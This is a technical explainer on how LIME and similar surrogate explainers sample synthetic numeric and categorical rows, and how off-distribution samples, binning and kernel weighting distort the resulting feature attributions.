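# Synthetic data for explaining black-box models: how numeric and categorical features are sampled, and what unrealistic points do to the explanation

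## Why explainers make up data, and how unrealistic rows arise

In the explanation of machine-learning models, synthetic data are invented rows of a table. A program feeds these rows to a trained model and analyzes the predictions to describe how the model uses its inputs. Each row might represent a loan applicant, a patient or a household, and each column, or feature, records one fact about them. Numeric features are quantities such as age or income, and categorical features are labels from a fixed list, such as occupations or regions.

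Many of the most accurate models for such tables are hard to read. A random forest averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, too many for a person to follow at once. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) calls a model a "black box" if its internals are unknown to the observer, as with a vendor's secret scoring formula, or known but beyond human understanding. Explanation methods that work from outside treat both cases the same way, as a trained model that the explainer can query for predictions but does not look inside. They produce post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure generates after training. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used explainer LIME, argues that this restriction gives flexibility, because a method that needs only predictions works on any classifier,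 including future ones.

To explain why a model refused a particular applicant, an explainer needs the model's predictions for people much like that applicant, and the training data may contain very few. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, make this objection to a variant of LIME that uses only training rows. Its explanations do not change from run to run, but they may approximate the model badly where training points are sparse. Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, points out that the model returns a prediction for any point in the feature space, so an explainer that invents rows can collect as many labelled ones as computing time allows.

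Explainers also make up data to separate the effects of features that move together, and this causes much of the difficulty with synthetic data. If two columns always rise and fall together in the real data, no real row shows what the model does when only one of them changes. To separate their effects, the explainer has to change one without the other and query the model on rows that real data would not contain.

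### Draw, label, weight, fit

Most explainers of this type go through the same four steps.

1. The explainer draws a set of made-up rows, the synthetic neighbourhood of the row it has to explain.
2. It passes each synthetic row to the black box and records the prediction as that row's label.
3. It gives each row a weight, larger for rows that are closer to the explained row.
4. It fits a surrogate model, something simple enough to read such as a linear model or a small tree, to the weighted rows and their labels.

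The user sees only the surrogate's coefficients if it is a linear model, or its conditions if it is a tree. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) stress in *bLIMEy* that LIME is one member of the family of surrogate explainers and that a designer can replace the sampler or the surrogate to suit the task.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the fitting step as a weighted least-squares problem with a penalty for complexity:

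$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the row to explain, and $f$ is the black box, which returns a number such as the probability of default. The explainer draws $N$ synthetic rows, and $z_i$ is the $i$-th. The surrogate may use a simplified version of that row, $z_i'$, in which an exact income becomes, say, "same income band as $x$" or "different band". $G$ is the set of surrogates the designer allows, $g$ is any one of them, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that grows with the complexity of $g$, for instance with the number of non-zero coefficients. The symbol $\arg\min$ means the $g$ that makes the whole expression smallest, and $\xi(x)$ is that surrogate.

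The weight of row $z_i$ is $\pi_x(z_i)=\exp(-D(x,z_i)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between rows and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance from $x$. A row at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37, and a row at distance $2\sigma$ has weight 0.02.

The formula does not include true outcomes (who actually defaulted), so the surrogate describes the model whether or not the model is right. The formula also has no term for how plausible a row is, so an impossible row gets the same weight as a real one at the same distance.

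Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions on a stated set of rows. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) computes it like accuracy, with the black box's predictions in place of the true labels. Least squares fits the surrogate to the synthetic rows, so a good score on those rows doesn't show how well it matches the black box on real ones.

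### What each type of column needs

A numeric column has no finite list of values to draw from, so a sampler has to choose a shape for its draws, such as a normal curve or bins cut at the quantiles, and a spread around some centre. Both choices can produce unrealistic values even within a single column. A normal curve may give a negative age. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) note in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that an evenly spaced grid over a skewed column puts many values in the gap between the bulk of the data and a few outliers.

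Categorical features can't be changed in small steps. An income can go from 30,000 to 31,000, but nothing lies between "nurse" and "welder", and a distance function often records only whether two labels match. The sampler has to pick from a list of labels, and it needs a probability for each. Uniform sampling gives every label the same chance. Frequency-matched sampling uses each label's frequency in the training data, which is more realistic but produces few rows with rare labels. Gruber warns that a sample may miss an infrequent category altogether. A label that one person in 1,000 has will be absent from 37% of samples of 1,000 rows. Trying every combination is impractical, since ten columns with five labels each already allow almost ten million.

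### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

A sampler can match the distribution of every column and still produce unrealistic rows, because the columns' separate distributions don't determine how their values combine. The joint distribution of two columns gives the probability $p(a,b)$ of each combination of values. The marginal distribution of the first column, $p_A(a)=\sum_b p(a,b)$, gives the probability of each of its values regardless of the second column's value. The conditional distribution $p(b\mid a)=p(a,b)/p_A(a)$ gives the probability of each value of the second column among rows where the first has the value $a$.

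Marginal sampling draws each column independently from its own distribution, so each row comes from the product $p_A(a)\,p_B(b)$. Summing that product over $b$ gives $p_A(a)$, because the $p_B(b)$ add up to one, so each column keeps its own distribution exactly. But the product equals the joint distribution only when the columns are independent in the original data, that is, when $p(b\mid a)$ is the same for every $a$.

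Suppose a dataset has 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the women are pregnant. If an explainer samples sex and pregnancy independently, each at its frequency in the data, the probability that a synthetic row describes a pregnant man is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

| | Real data | Separate draws, expected per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | 50 | 25 |
| Women, not pregnant | 450 | 475 |
| Pregnant men | 0 | 25 |
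| Men, not pregnant | 500 | 475 |

Both versions contain 500 women and 50 pregnant people, so checking one feature at a time reveals no problem. But in the independently sampled version, half of the pregnant people are men. Conditional sampling would draw sex first and then pregnancy, with a probability of 10% for women and zero for men, so it would produce no pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use the same example in *Please Stop Permuting Features* to argue against methods that shuffle one column of a table to measure how much the model depended on it.

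Shuffling breaks the links between features, just as separate draws do, because it puts real values into new combinations. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) gives the examples of a person who graduated from high school before being born and a person who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County at once. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children. Such a row is an off-distribution point, a synthetic row that real data would never or almost never contain.

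Some of these links are probabilistic and others hold by construction, a distinction that *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) draws in a case study on poverty estimation. In a household survey, minors skip the questions about work, so no real row can contain a six-year-old's answer to them. Preprocessing adds more links that hold by construction. One-hot encoding turns a categorical column into several yes/no columns, one per label, and exactly one of them must be "yes". With three equally common labels, sampling the columns independently satisfies this rule in only 4 of 9 rows on average. The other rows have no label or several.

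Unrealistic rows are harder to spot in numeric columns. Suppose two features are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the real data their values always lie within 0.1 of each other. The real rows form a narrow band along the diagonal of a unit square, but sampling each feature separately and uniformly spreads the synthetic rows over the whole square. The two triangles outside the band have legs of 0.9 and together cover 0.9² = 0.81 of the square, so 81% of the synthetic rows are off-distribution. Many are far from the band, and in a quarter of all synthetic rows the two values differ by more than 0.5.

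Unrealistic rows become more common with more columns. If a table has five such pairs, each independent of the others, the probability that a synthetic row is realistic in all five is 0.19⁵, or about 1 in 4,000. A neighbourhood of 5,000 rows would contain about one such row.

Real data rarely follow such a strict rule, but the same pattern appears when features are only correlated. Hooker and Mentch plot two uniform features with a correlation of 0.9. The data cluster along the diagonal, while the shuffled points fill the square. *Variable importance without impossible data* shows the same pattern for waist and hip size.

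### Three separate faults

Unrealistic rows matter because they make the model extrapolate, or predict in a region where it had little or no training data. Training does little to constrain these predictions. According to *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), models make different predictions in these regions even when they fit the same data and do similarly well on a test set. The test set doesn't reveal these differences because its rows normally come from the same joint distribution as the training rows.

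The pregnancy example shows how unrealistic rows can affect a surrogate. Suppose two trees predict the chance of a hospital stay, and in the real data both give 0.9 for pregnant women and 0.1 for everyone else. The first tree splits on pregnancy alone, so it also gives 0.9 for a pregnant man. The second splits on sex first and on pregnancy only among women, so it gives a pregnant man 0.1. A linear surrogate fitted to the frequency-matched rows, all with equal weight, has a pregnancy coefficient of 0.8 for the first tree and 0.4 for the second. For a pregnant woman, the second surrogate predicts 0.52, while the tree predicts 0.9. Weighting rows by closeness reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the squared distance is the number of mismatched cells and $\sigma$ is 1, the surrogate for a pregnant woman under the second tree has a pregnancy coefficient of about 0.58.

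One can reply that the surrogates should differ because the two trees are different functions. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* accepts that this kind of probing can help with debugging, but argues that most people who want an explanation are interested in how the model behaves where it is qualified to predict. Extrapolation may also be harmless in a given case. Gruber had no problems with unrealistic rows and attributed this to most models behaving reasonably where data are sparse, but this is an impression from a few data sets, not a test.

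Rows can also lie too far from the case being explained, even when all of them are realistic and the model predicts well on each. Suppose a model with one input returns $x^2$, and the rows are spread evenly from −3 to 3. If all rows have equal weight, the best straight line through the predictions is flat, although the curve has a slope of 2 at $x=1$. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) call this the locality issue in *Which LIME should I trust?*. Sampling closer to the case fixes this, and for numeric columns it can also reduce extrapolation. In the band example, draws within 0.05 of each value around the point (0.5, 0.5) never leave the band. Staying close doesn't prevent unrealistic rows in the same way for categorical columns, because changing one cell can turn a man in the data into a pregnant man.

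Because the synthetic rows are drawn at random, another random seed produces different rows and so a somewhat different surrogate. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the explainer repeats the sampling with another seed. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, use the word more broadly, to cover small changes to the explained row as well. For *S-LIME* (2021), researchers trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on a single test case, each time drawing 1,000 synthetic rows and listing the top five features. Only three features appeared in the list consistently.

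More rows reduce this noise. The random error in a coefficient is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many. A wider kernel also helps, because it gives more rows substantial weight, but as Gruber notes, it makes the explanation less local. Extra rows do not fix extrapolation. With a million rows instead of 1,000, drawing sex and pregnancy separately would produce about 25,000 pregnant men, and the equal-weight surrogate for the second tree would have a pregnancy coefficient very close to 0.4 on every seed.

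## LIME: drawing each column separately

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, began as a way to explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. The program deletes random words from a text, or paints over random patches of an image, and queries the model on the result. It encodes each altered input for the surrogate as a list of 1s and 0s, with 1 for each part kept and 0 for each part removed. The surrogate's coefficient for a word estimates how much the presence of that word adds to the prediction.

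An explainer can't delete a value from a table row. A credit model, for example, needs an age for every applicant, so the explainer has to replace the age with another one. The rule for choosing the replacement comes from LIME's software more than from the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out that the method started with text and images and that the public implementation also has a version for tables. That version uses marginal sampling, which draws a new value for each column separately. LIME's developers list better sampling for tables, including conditional sampling, among the improvements they want.

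### The Python default, step by step

The Python package first summarizes the training data one column at a time. It cuts each numeric column at its quartiles, which normally gives four bins with about a quarter of the training values in each. For each bin it stores the edges, the mean and the standard deviation. For a categorical column it stores the frequency of each label. These summaries contain no information about how the columns vary together. Garreau and von Luxburg observe that two features can therefore be highly correlated in the training data without being correlated in the sample.

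To explain a row whose columns are all numeric, the program then does the following.

1. For each column it picks a bin at random, with a probability equal to the bin's share of the training data.
2. It draws a value inside that bin.
3. It records 1 if the bin is the one that contains the explained row's value, and 0 otherwise.
4. It passes the drawn values to the black box and stores the prediction.
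5. It weights each synthetic row by the number of 1s in its record.
6. It fits a ridge regression that predicts the black box's output from the 1s and 0s. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients.

The default neighbourhood has 5,000 rows. The first is the row being explained, and the other 4,999 are synthetic. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with this many rows and the default settings, the ridge penalty makes almost no difference to the coefficients.

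Suppose LIME is explaining the prediction for an applicant who is 45, works 40 hours a week and has savings of 3,000. It might draw an age of 23.6 from the lowest age bin, 39.2 hours from the bin that contains 40, and savings of 11,450 from the top bin. The black box receives (23.6, 39.2, 11,450), while the surrogate receives (0, 1, 0) because only the hours fall in the same bin as the applicant's. An age of 70 would also be encoded as 0, so the surrogate can't treat it differently from an age of 23.6.

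The bins make the output easier to read, because a statement such as "age between 37 and 48 raises the predicted risk by 0.08" gives a range of values as well as the name of a feature. But binning also means that the explained row has no influence on steps 1 and 2. With the same random seed, two very different applicants get the same 4,999 synthetic rows, and only the match records and the weights differ. Sokol and Flach (2020) likewise write in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that binning before sampling gives data that look more like a global neighbourhood than a local one.

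### Inside a bin

In step 2, the program draws from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. If the bin runs from $l$ to $u$, and the training values inside it have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the density of a drawn value $t$ is

$$\rho(t)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{u-\mu}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l-\mu}{s}\right)}\qquad\text{for } l\le t\le u,$$

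and zero outside the bin. $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. The denominator is the share of the full bell curve that lies inside the bin, and dividing by it makes the total probability one.

Even within a single bin, this doesn't quite reproduce the training data. If the training ages in a bin from 30 to 40 are spread evenly, their mean is 35 and their standard deviation is about 2.9. The truncated normal with those settings has a density of 0.15 at 35 and 0.034 at the edges, so a value near the centre is about 4.5 times as likely as one near an edge. The drawn values have a standard deviation of only about 2.35. Across the whole column, the sample has a hump in each bin and a dip at each quartile, whether or not the data do.

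Published descriptions disagree on how LIME turns a bin back into a number. Sokol and Flach say it samples uniformly within the bin. Garreau and von Luxburg, whose revised text follows the code as of April 2022, say it samples from a truncated normal, and version 0.2.0.1 of the package also does this. If the developers did switch from uniform sampling to the truncated normal, they did so by April 2022, but the earlier account may have been a loose description. LIME's documentation introduces the table explainer by describing normal draws over the whole column, although it lists the quartile bins as on by default.

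Columns with many repeated values can cause errors at this step. If 90% of applicants have no savings, all three quartiles are zero. The code correctly merges them into one boundary and keeps two bins, "zero or less" and "more than zero", which it draws with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But when the repeated value is the column's minimum and is not zero, the code returns the wrong value. Suppose more than a quarter of the households in a survey have one member, the smallest possible number. The lowest bin then starts and ends at 1, and for a bin without width the code returns the standardized value, 0, instead of the original value, 1. The black box then receives households with no members, and if the explained household has one member, the program records these rows as matches.

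Two other problems with the sampled values are less serious. The draws are continuous, so a column of whole numbers can get values such as 1.6 children. The draws also never fall outside the range of the training data. An applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data is placed in the top bin, and LIME explains the prediction using rows that all have lower incomes. Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis leaves out such cases.

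### Normal draws without bins

If a user switches the bins off, the program draws each numeric value from a single normal distribution with the column's standard deviation. It then gives the surrogate the values themselves, in units of that standard deviation, instead of the match records. A numeric feature's coefficient is then the change in the prediction per standard deviation of that feature.

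By default, LIME centres the curve on the column's training mean. If someone's income is three standard deviations above the mean, only about 30 of the 5,000 rows have an income within half a standard deviation of theirs. The `sample_around_instance` setting moves the centre to the explained row's value, which raises that number to about 1,900. It only works when the bins are off, and it doesn't change how LIME draws categorical columns.

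Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared the two modes on UCI Adult, an extract of the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained a random forest on it and explained the predictions for 120 people from the test set. The main experiment measured what happens when a data engineer rounds age into bins, so Patel turned off LIME's own binning, which would have binned age in the control condition too.

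Without bins, the surrogate had a median weighted $R^2$ of 0.545, so it reproduced a little over half of the variation in the forest's predictions. With the default bins, the fit was better, at 0.623. But the two scores come from different synthetic rows and different surrogate inputs, so they do not show which mode describes the forest better on real people.

### The R package and the uniform alternative

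The R version of LIME offers three ways to draw a numeric value. By default it also picks a quartile bin, but then draws uniformly between the bin's edges. With the bins off, it draws from a kernel density estimate, a smooth curve made by placing a small bump on every training value and adding up the bumps. The third option is a single normal curve centred on the training mean, as in Python. The simplest alternative to these is a uniform draw between the column's smallest and largest values.

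Two artificial columns of 10,000 values each show how much the choice matters. The first contains incomes with a skewed, exponential distribution, a mean of 40,000 and a maximum of 400,000. The second contains the ages of everyone in a primary school and has no values between 11 and 25, because 80% of the people are pupils spread evenly from 5 to 11 and 20% are staff spread evenly from 25 to 65.

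| Sampler | Incomes above 200,000 | Incomes below zero | Ages between 11 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data themselves | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform over the whole range | 50% | 0% | 23% |
| Uniform within quartile bins (R default) | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Truncated normal within quartile bins (Python default) | 0.1% | 0% | 5% |
| One normal curve (option in both) | under 0.01% | 16% | 34% |
| Kernel density (R option) | 0.7% | 4% | 2% |

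Uniform draws over the whole range cover every region equally, which helps when studying how the model behaves across its whole input space. In the skewed column, however, half the draws are incomes that fewer than one person in a hundred has. Quartile bins limit this, since only a quarter of the draws fall in the top bin. But that bin runs from about 55,000 to 400,000, and R draws uniformly across it.

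The truncated normal instead produces too few high incomes. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that it can be a poor choice for data with heavy tails, as in finance, where extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Both binned methods can also draw values from a gap inside a bin. In the school, the top quartile of ages runs from just below 11 to 65, so both methods produce teenagers.

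A mean and a standard deviation describe neither column well, so the single normal curve makes 16% of the incomes negative and puts more ages in the gap than any other sampler. The kernel density follows the data most closely. Its errors come from the width of the bumps, which extend below zero and just past the age of 11 (the figures assume R's standard rule for choosing that width). None of the samplers in the table prevents unrealistic combinations of columns, so even one that matched each column's distribution perfectly would produce the pregnant men of the earlier example.

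### Frequency-matched labels

For a categorical column, the Python package draws labels in proportion to their frequency in the training data and records 1 if the drawn label matches the explained row's, or 0 if it doesn't. The black box receives the sampled label, but the surrogate receives only the 1 or 0. The surrogate therefore compares the explained row's label with a mixture of all the others, in which common labels count for more.

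The mixture can hide large differences. In a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, 26% of the mushrooms have a foul odour, 44% have none, and the rest have one of seven other odours. A random forest gives one foul-smelling mushroom a probability of 1.0 of being poisonous. Changing only its odour lowers that probability to 0.70 if the new value is "none", and to between 0.86 and 0.89 if it is any of the seven other odours. Weighted by their frequencies, the alternatives average 0.77, a drop of 0.23. LIME's coefficient for "odour = foul" is 0.26, close to that drop. But the coefficient doesn't show that changing the odour to "none" lowers the probability more than twice as much as changing it to another odour. The same forest would also get a different coefficient in data with a different mix of odours.

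Even a default neighbourhood can miss a rare label. If a label has a frequency of 0.0002, it is missing from all 4,999 synthetic rows in about 37% of runs. For a label that appears in only one of UCI Adult's 32,561 training rows, the figure is 86%, so most explanations can't reflect how the black box treats that label.

The problem is worse when the person whose prediction is being explained has the rare label. The first row of the neighbourhood is that person, so it always has the label. In 37% of runs no other row has it, and the label's coefficient depends on a single prediction. The ridge penalty, negligible elsewhere, then has a large effect. With a row weight of 1 and a penalty of 1, the coefficient is about half the gap between that prediction and what the rest of the surrogate would predict.

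Sampling the labels uniformly would avoid this. With 15 occupations, each would appear in about 333 rows. But an occupation with a frequency of 0.0002 in the data would be over 300 times as common in the neighbourhood, and the explanation would weight the model's behaviour on it as heavily as on the most common occupation.

### One-hot columns

Many models accept only numbers, so data engineers often one-hot encode a table before anyone thinks about explanations. If the user passes the encoded table to LIME, the program treats every yes/no column as a separate feature. Patel notes that this produces rows with two occupations or none.

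With the quartile bins on, LIME draws each yes/no column separately. If there are 15 equally common occupations, each column has a 1/15 chance of being "yes", and only 38% of rows have exactly one occupation. Another 36% have none, and 26% have two or more. If the original table has eight categorical columns like this, only about 1 row in 2,300 has exactly one value for each. With the bins off, LIME draws each yes/no column from a normal curve, so a row can have 0.31 for nurse and −0.18 for welder. With a frequency of 1/15, about 39% of the draws are negative.

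Coding the occupations as whole numbers from 0 to 14 can also cause a problem. According to LIME's documentation, the program treats every column as continuous unless the user lists it as categorical. If a user forgets to list occupation, LIME divides the codes at their quartiles and may give the model a point whose occupation is 6.4.

The remedy is to give LIME the table before encoding, name the categorical columns, and do the encoding inside the function that calls the model. Patel did this for UCI Adult, so LIME worked with 12 columns, eight of them categorical, and the forest received 106 after encoding. Every synthetic person then had exactly one occupation, and LIME gave occupation a single coefficient instead of the 15 it would have had with the encoded table.

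Patel calls this "a mitigation and not a solution", because LIME still draws each whole category independently of the other columns. It can give someone the relationship "husband" and the marital status "never married". UCI Adult's `education-num` column repeats the education level as a number, and Patel dropped it to avoid splitting one piece of information across two features. If it stays, LIME draws the level and its number separately, and they match only by chance.

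### How far the rows are from the case

LIME relies on the weights to make the explanation local, since the draws themselves are not. With the bins on, the squared distance between a synthetic row and the explained row is the number of columns in which they don't match. The code takes the square root of the weight in Ribeiro and colleagues' formula, so a row with $m$ mismatches has the weight

$$\pi=\sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right)}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

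The default kernel width $\sigma$ depends on the number of columns $d$. Garreau and von Luxburg print it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, but the code sets it to $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which is smaller. For a row that differs from the explained row in every bin, $m=d$, and the code's width gives a weight of $\exp(-1/1.125)=0.41$, or 41% of the explained row's own weight. The printed width would give 0.51. In both versions $d$ cancels out, so the lowest possible weight is the same for a table with five columns as for one with 500.

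Close matches are very rare. With ten numeric columns and four equally full bins in each, the probability that a random row shares all ten bins with the case is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. The number of matching bins per row follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5.

| Bins shared with the case, out of 10 | Expected rows among 4,999 | Weight of each row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 0.41 |
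| 2 | 1,408 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 292 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

Only about one explanation in 200 would include a synthetic row from the same ten bins as the case. Weighting the rows raises the average number of matching bins only from 2.5 to 2.67, so a weighted neighbourhood is almost the same as an unweighted one. Even a row that matches in all ten bins may not have values close to the case's. When Patel divided age in UCI Adult into three bins with about the same number of people in each, the top bin ran from 44 to 90.

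Other software can weaken the weighting further. *Source code for lime_tabular*, the DIANNA explanation library's wrapper for running LIME on tables, sets the kernel width to 25 by default, whatever the number of columns. With ten binned columns, a row that differs from the explained row in every bin then has a weight of 0.992. The surrogate is in effect a linear summary of the model over the whole training range, although its coefficients still refer to the explained row's bins.

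A narrower kernel makes the neighbourhood more local but gives most rows weights near zero. With a width of 0.5 and ten columns, the weighted average number of matching bins rises to about seven, but the weighted sample contains only about as much information as two or three equally weighted rows. With the bins off, a kernel that is too narrow can leave no usable rows. The R package then stops and shows an error message with advice to switch the bins on or widen the kernel.

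Centring the draws on the case helps most in tables with few numeric columns. With ten numeric columns, and normal draws with the same standard deviation as the training data, about one row in 15,000 lies within half a standard deviation of the case in every column. To produce mostly close rows, the sampler would also have to make smaller changes or change fewer columns at a time.

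## What LIME's sampling does to its answers

LIME draws its rows at random, so every coefficient it reports is an estimate. As the number of rows grows, the estimate converges to a fixed value. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for this value for LIME's default tabular version, which bins numeric features. The formula shows which errors remain no matter how many rows LIME draws.

### What the coefficients converge to

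Suppose each numeric column is split into $p$ bins with equal shares of the training data. For a synthetic row $z$, let $r_j$ be 1 if its value in column $j$ falls in the same bin as the explained row's value, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate predicts $f(z)$ from the $r_j$ values and an intercept. The calculation is easiest when the kernel is so wide that every row has a weight of 1.

LIME draws the columns independently, so the records are independent of each other. In least squares with independent inputs, each coefficient converges to the value it would have if its input were the only one:

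$$\beta_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_j,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(r_j)}$$

A share $1/p$ of the rows match in column $j$, so the variance is $\frac1p\left(1-\frac1p\right)$. The covariance is $E[r_jf]-E[r_j]\,E[f]$, where $E$ is the average over all synthetic rows. The product $r_jf$ is zero for rows that don't match, so its average is $\frac1p$ times the average prediction among rows that do. That makes the covariance $\frac1p\left(E[f\mid r_j=1]-E[f]\right)$, and dividing by the variance gives

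$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(E[f\mid r_j=1]-E[f]\Bigr).$$

With four bins, the coefficient is the model's average over rows in the explained row's bin minus its average over rows outside that bin, $E[f\mid r_j=1]-E[f\mid r_j=0]$. This equals 4/3 of the difference between the first average and the average over all rows, because the average over all rows includes the matching rows.

The argument changes little when the kernel width $\sigma$ is finite. Each row's weight is a product of one factor per column, 1 for a match and $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ for a mismatch, so the columns stay independent after weighting. Garreau and von Luxburg's general formula then reduces to the same difference, with weighted averages instead of plain ones. With ten columns and the package's default width, the factor for a mismatch is 0.915, which is close enough to 1 for the wide-kernel formula to be a good approximation.

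An example shows how unrealistic rows affect these averages. Suppose two models score households by income and spending, each divided into numbered bins, and in the training data a household's two bin numbers are always equal or adjacent. The "income-only" model returns 0.1 times the income bin number. The "switching" model returns the same scores for these realistic combinations, but returns 0.1 times the spending bin number when the two bins are further apart. The table gives the switching model's scores, with unrealistic combinations in italics.

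| | Spending bin 1 | Spending bin 2 | Spending bin 3 | Spending bin 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income bin 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | *0.3* | *0.4* | 0.225 |
| Income bin 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | *0.4* | 0.250 |
| Income bin 3 | *0.1* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.250 |
| Income bin 4 | *0.1* | *0.2* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

For a household in the top bin of both columns, the income-only model averages 0.4 in the top income bin and 0.25 overall, so the coefficient is 4/3 × 0.15 = 0.20 for income and zero for spending. For the switching model, the coefficients are 4/3 × 0.025 = 0.03 for income and 4/3 × 0.125 = 0.17 for spending. Both models give every real household the same score, yet LIME attributes the score to income for the first model and mainly to spending for the second. The difference comes entirely from the six italic boxes, which contain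 37.5% of the synthetic rows.

A narrower kernel doesn't help here. Both sets of coefficients are the same at every kernel width, since changing only this household's income can already produce an unrealistic row.

### Linear models and unused features

If the black box is a linear model with slope $\lambda_j$ in column $j$, the formula gives $\lambda_j$ times the difference between the average value in the explained row's bin and the average value in the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg consider it a strength of LIME that this result is proportional to $\lambda_j$. The result does not depend on the kernel width.

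The multiplier depends on the bin, however. For a column spread evenly from −10 to 10, the four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. With a slope of 1, a value in the top bin gets a coefficient of 10, and a value in the next bin down gets 3.3. A feature with a slope of 2 gets 6.7 in that second bin, so LIME ranks it below a feature with a slope of 1 in the top bin. A value in the bin just below zero gets −3.3, although the model's output rises with the feature everywhere. The negative sign is correct as a comparison with the other bins, but a reader could easily think it means that the output falls as the feature increases.

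With five bins instead of four, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and a value in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero whatever the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a linear model with ten features. Going from four bins to five moved all ten of LIME's coefficients for the same case close to zero.

A feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, because LIME draws each column separately. If the model ignores column $j$ and the other columns are drawn without regard to it, the average prediction is the same inside and outside the bin. In a test on wine-quality data, with a smooth nonlinear model that did not use the last six features, LIME's coefficients for those six scattered around zero. A sampler that preserved the correlations would not guarantee this, because rows in the bin would also tend to have particular values in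 columns that the model does use.

The guarantee applies only to features that the model ignores everywhere. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model whose output is $2x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $5x_4$ when it is positive. For a case with a negative $x_6$, the model ignores $x_4$, but about half of LIME's synthetic rows have a positive $x_6$, so the averages include outputs computed with $5x_4$. If $x_2$ and $x_4$ have the same distribution and the case lies in the same bin of each, the closed form gives $x_4$ a coefficient more than twice that of $x_2$ at the default width.

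Amoukou and Brunel plot LIME's scores for $x_1$ and $x_3$ and report that they are not zero. But their printed settings give both features a slope of zero in both formulas, so by Garreau and von Luxburg's result those scores should be noise. $x_4$ is better evidence for their objection. All the features in this model are independent, so no synthetic row is unrealistic, and the error comes only from rows too far from the case.

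### Boxes, trees and bumps

The explained row enters the formula only through its bins, so two rows that share a bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from noise. Suppose a tree refuses applicants who earn less than 30,000, and LIME's income bin runs from 25,000 to 40,000. Two otherwise identical applicants with incomes of 29,000 and 31,000 get opposite decisions but the same explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this on the wine data, where they could not distinguish the explanations of two wines with the same bins over repeated runs. Two nearly identical rows on either side of a bin edge, however, can get quite different explanations. Using more bins per column reduces the first problem but creates more edges.

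Garreau and von Luxburg found another artefact with tree models. They trained a tree on a function of two features that is flat over a square except for a bump in one part, then used LIME to explain the tree's predictions at three points. LIME gave high coefficients for the point near the bump, as hoped. The other two points were far from the bump but in the same bin of the first feature, and LIME still gave that feature a high coefficient.

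In a simplified version, the tree returns 1 in one of the 16 boxes of LIME's grid and 0 everywhere else. With two columns and the package's default kernel width, each mismatch multiplies a sample's weight by 0.64.

| Position of the explained row | Coefficient of feature 1 | Coefficient of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the bump's box | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| In the bump's bin for feature 1 only | 0.22 | −0.11 |

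The 0.22 arises because 22% of the synthetic rows in that bin of feature 1, by weight, land in the bump's box, while none of the rows in other bins do. LIME therefore reports a positive influence for feature 1, even though changing feature 1 never changes the prediction if the explained row keeps its value of feature 2.

A point in the box next to the bump and a point at the far end of the same strip both get 0.22, because LIME's weights don't depend on how far apart two bins are. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a distance measure that also uses the numeric values. They expect the artefact to be less visible with many columns, where such alignments are rarer.

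These results also apply to random forests. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the explanation of a forest that averages its trees is the average of the trees' explanations, including their artefacts.

### How far the theory reaches

The theorem assumes that the model's output is bounded and that the surrogate has no ridge penalty. Neither assumption matters much with the default settings, since a probability is bounded and the default penalty is negligible with 5,000 rows. The theorem also assumes that all columns are numeric, but the derivation above doesn't depend on equal bins. The difference-of-averages result should therefore also hold for a categorical column, with the frequency of the explained row's label in place of $1/p$.

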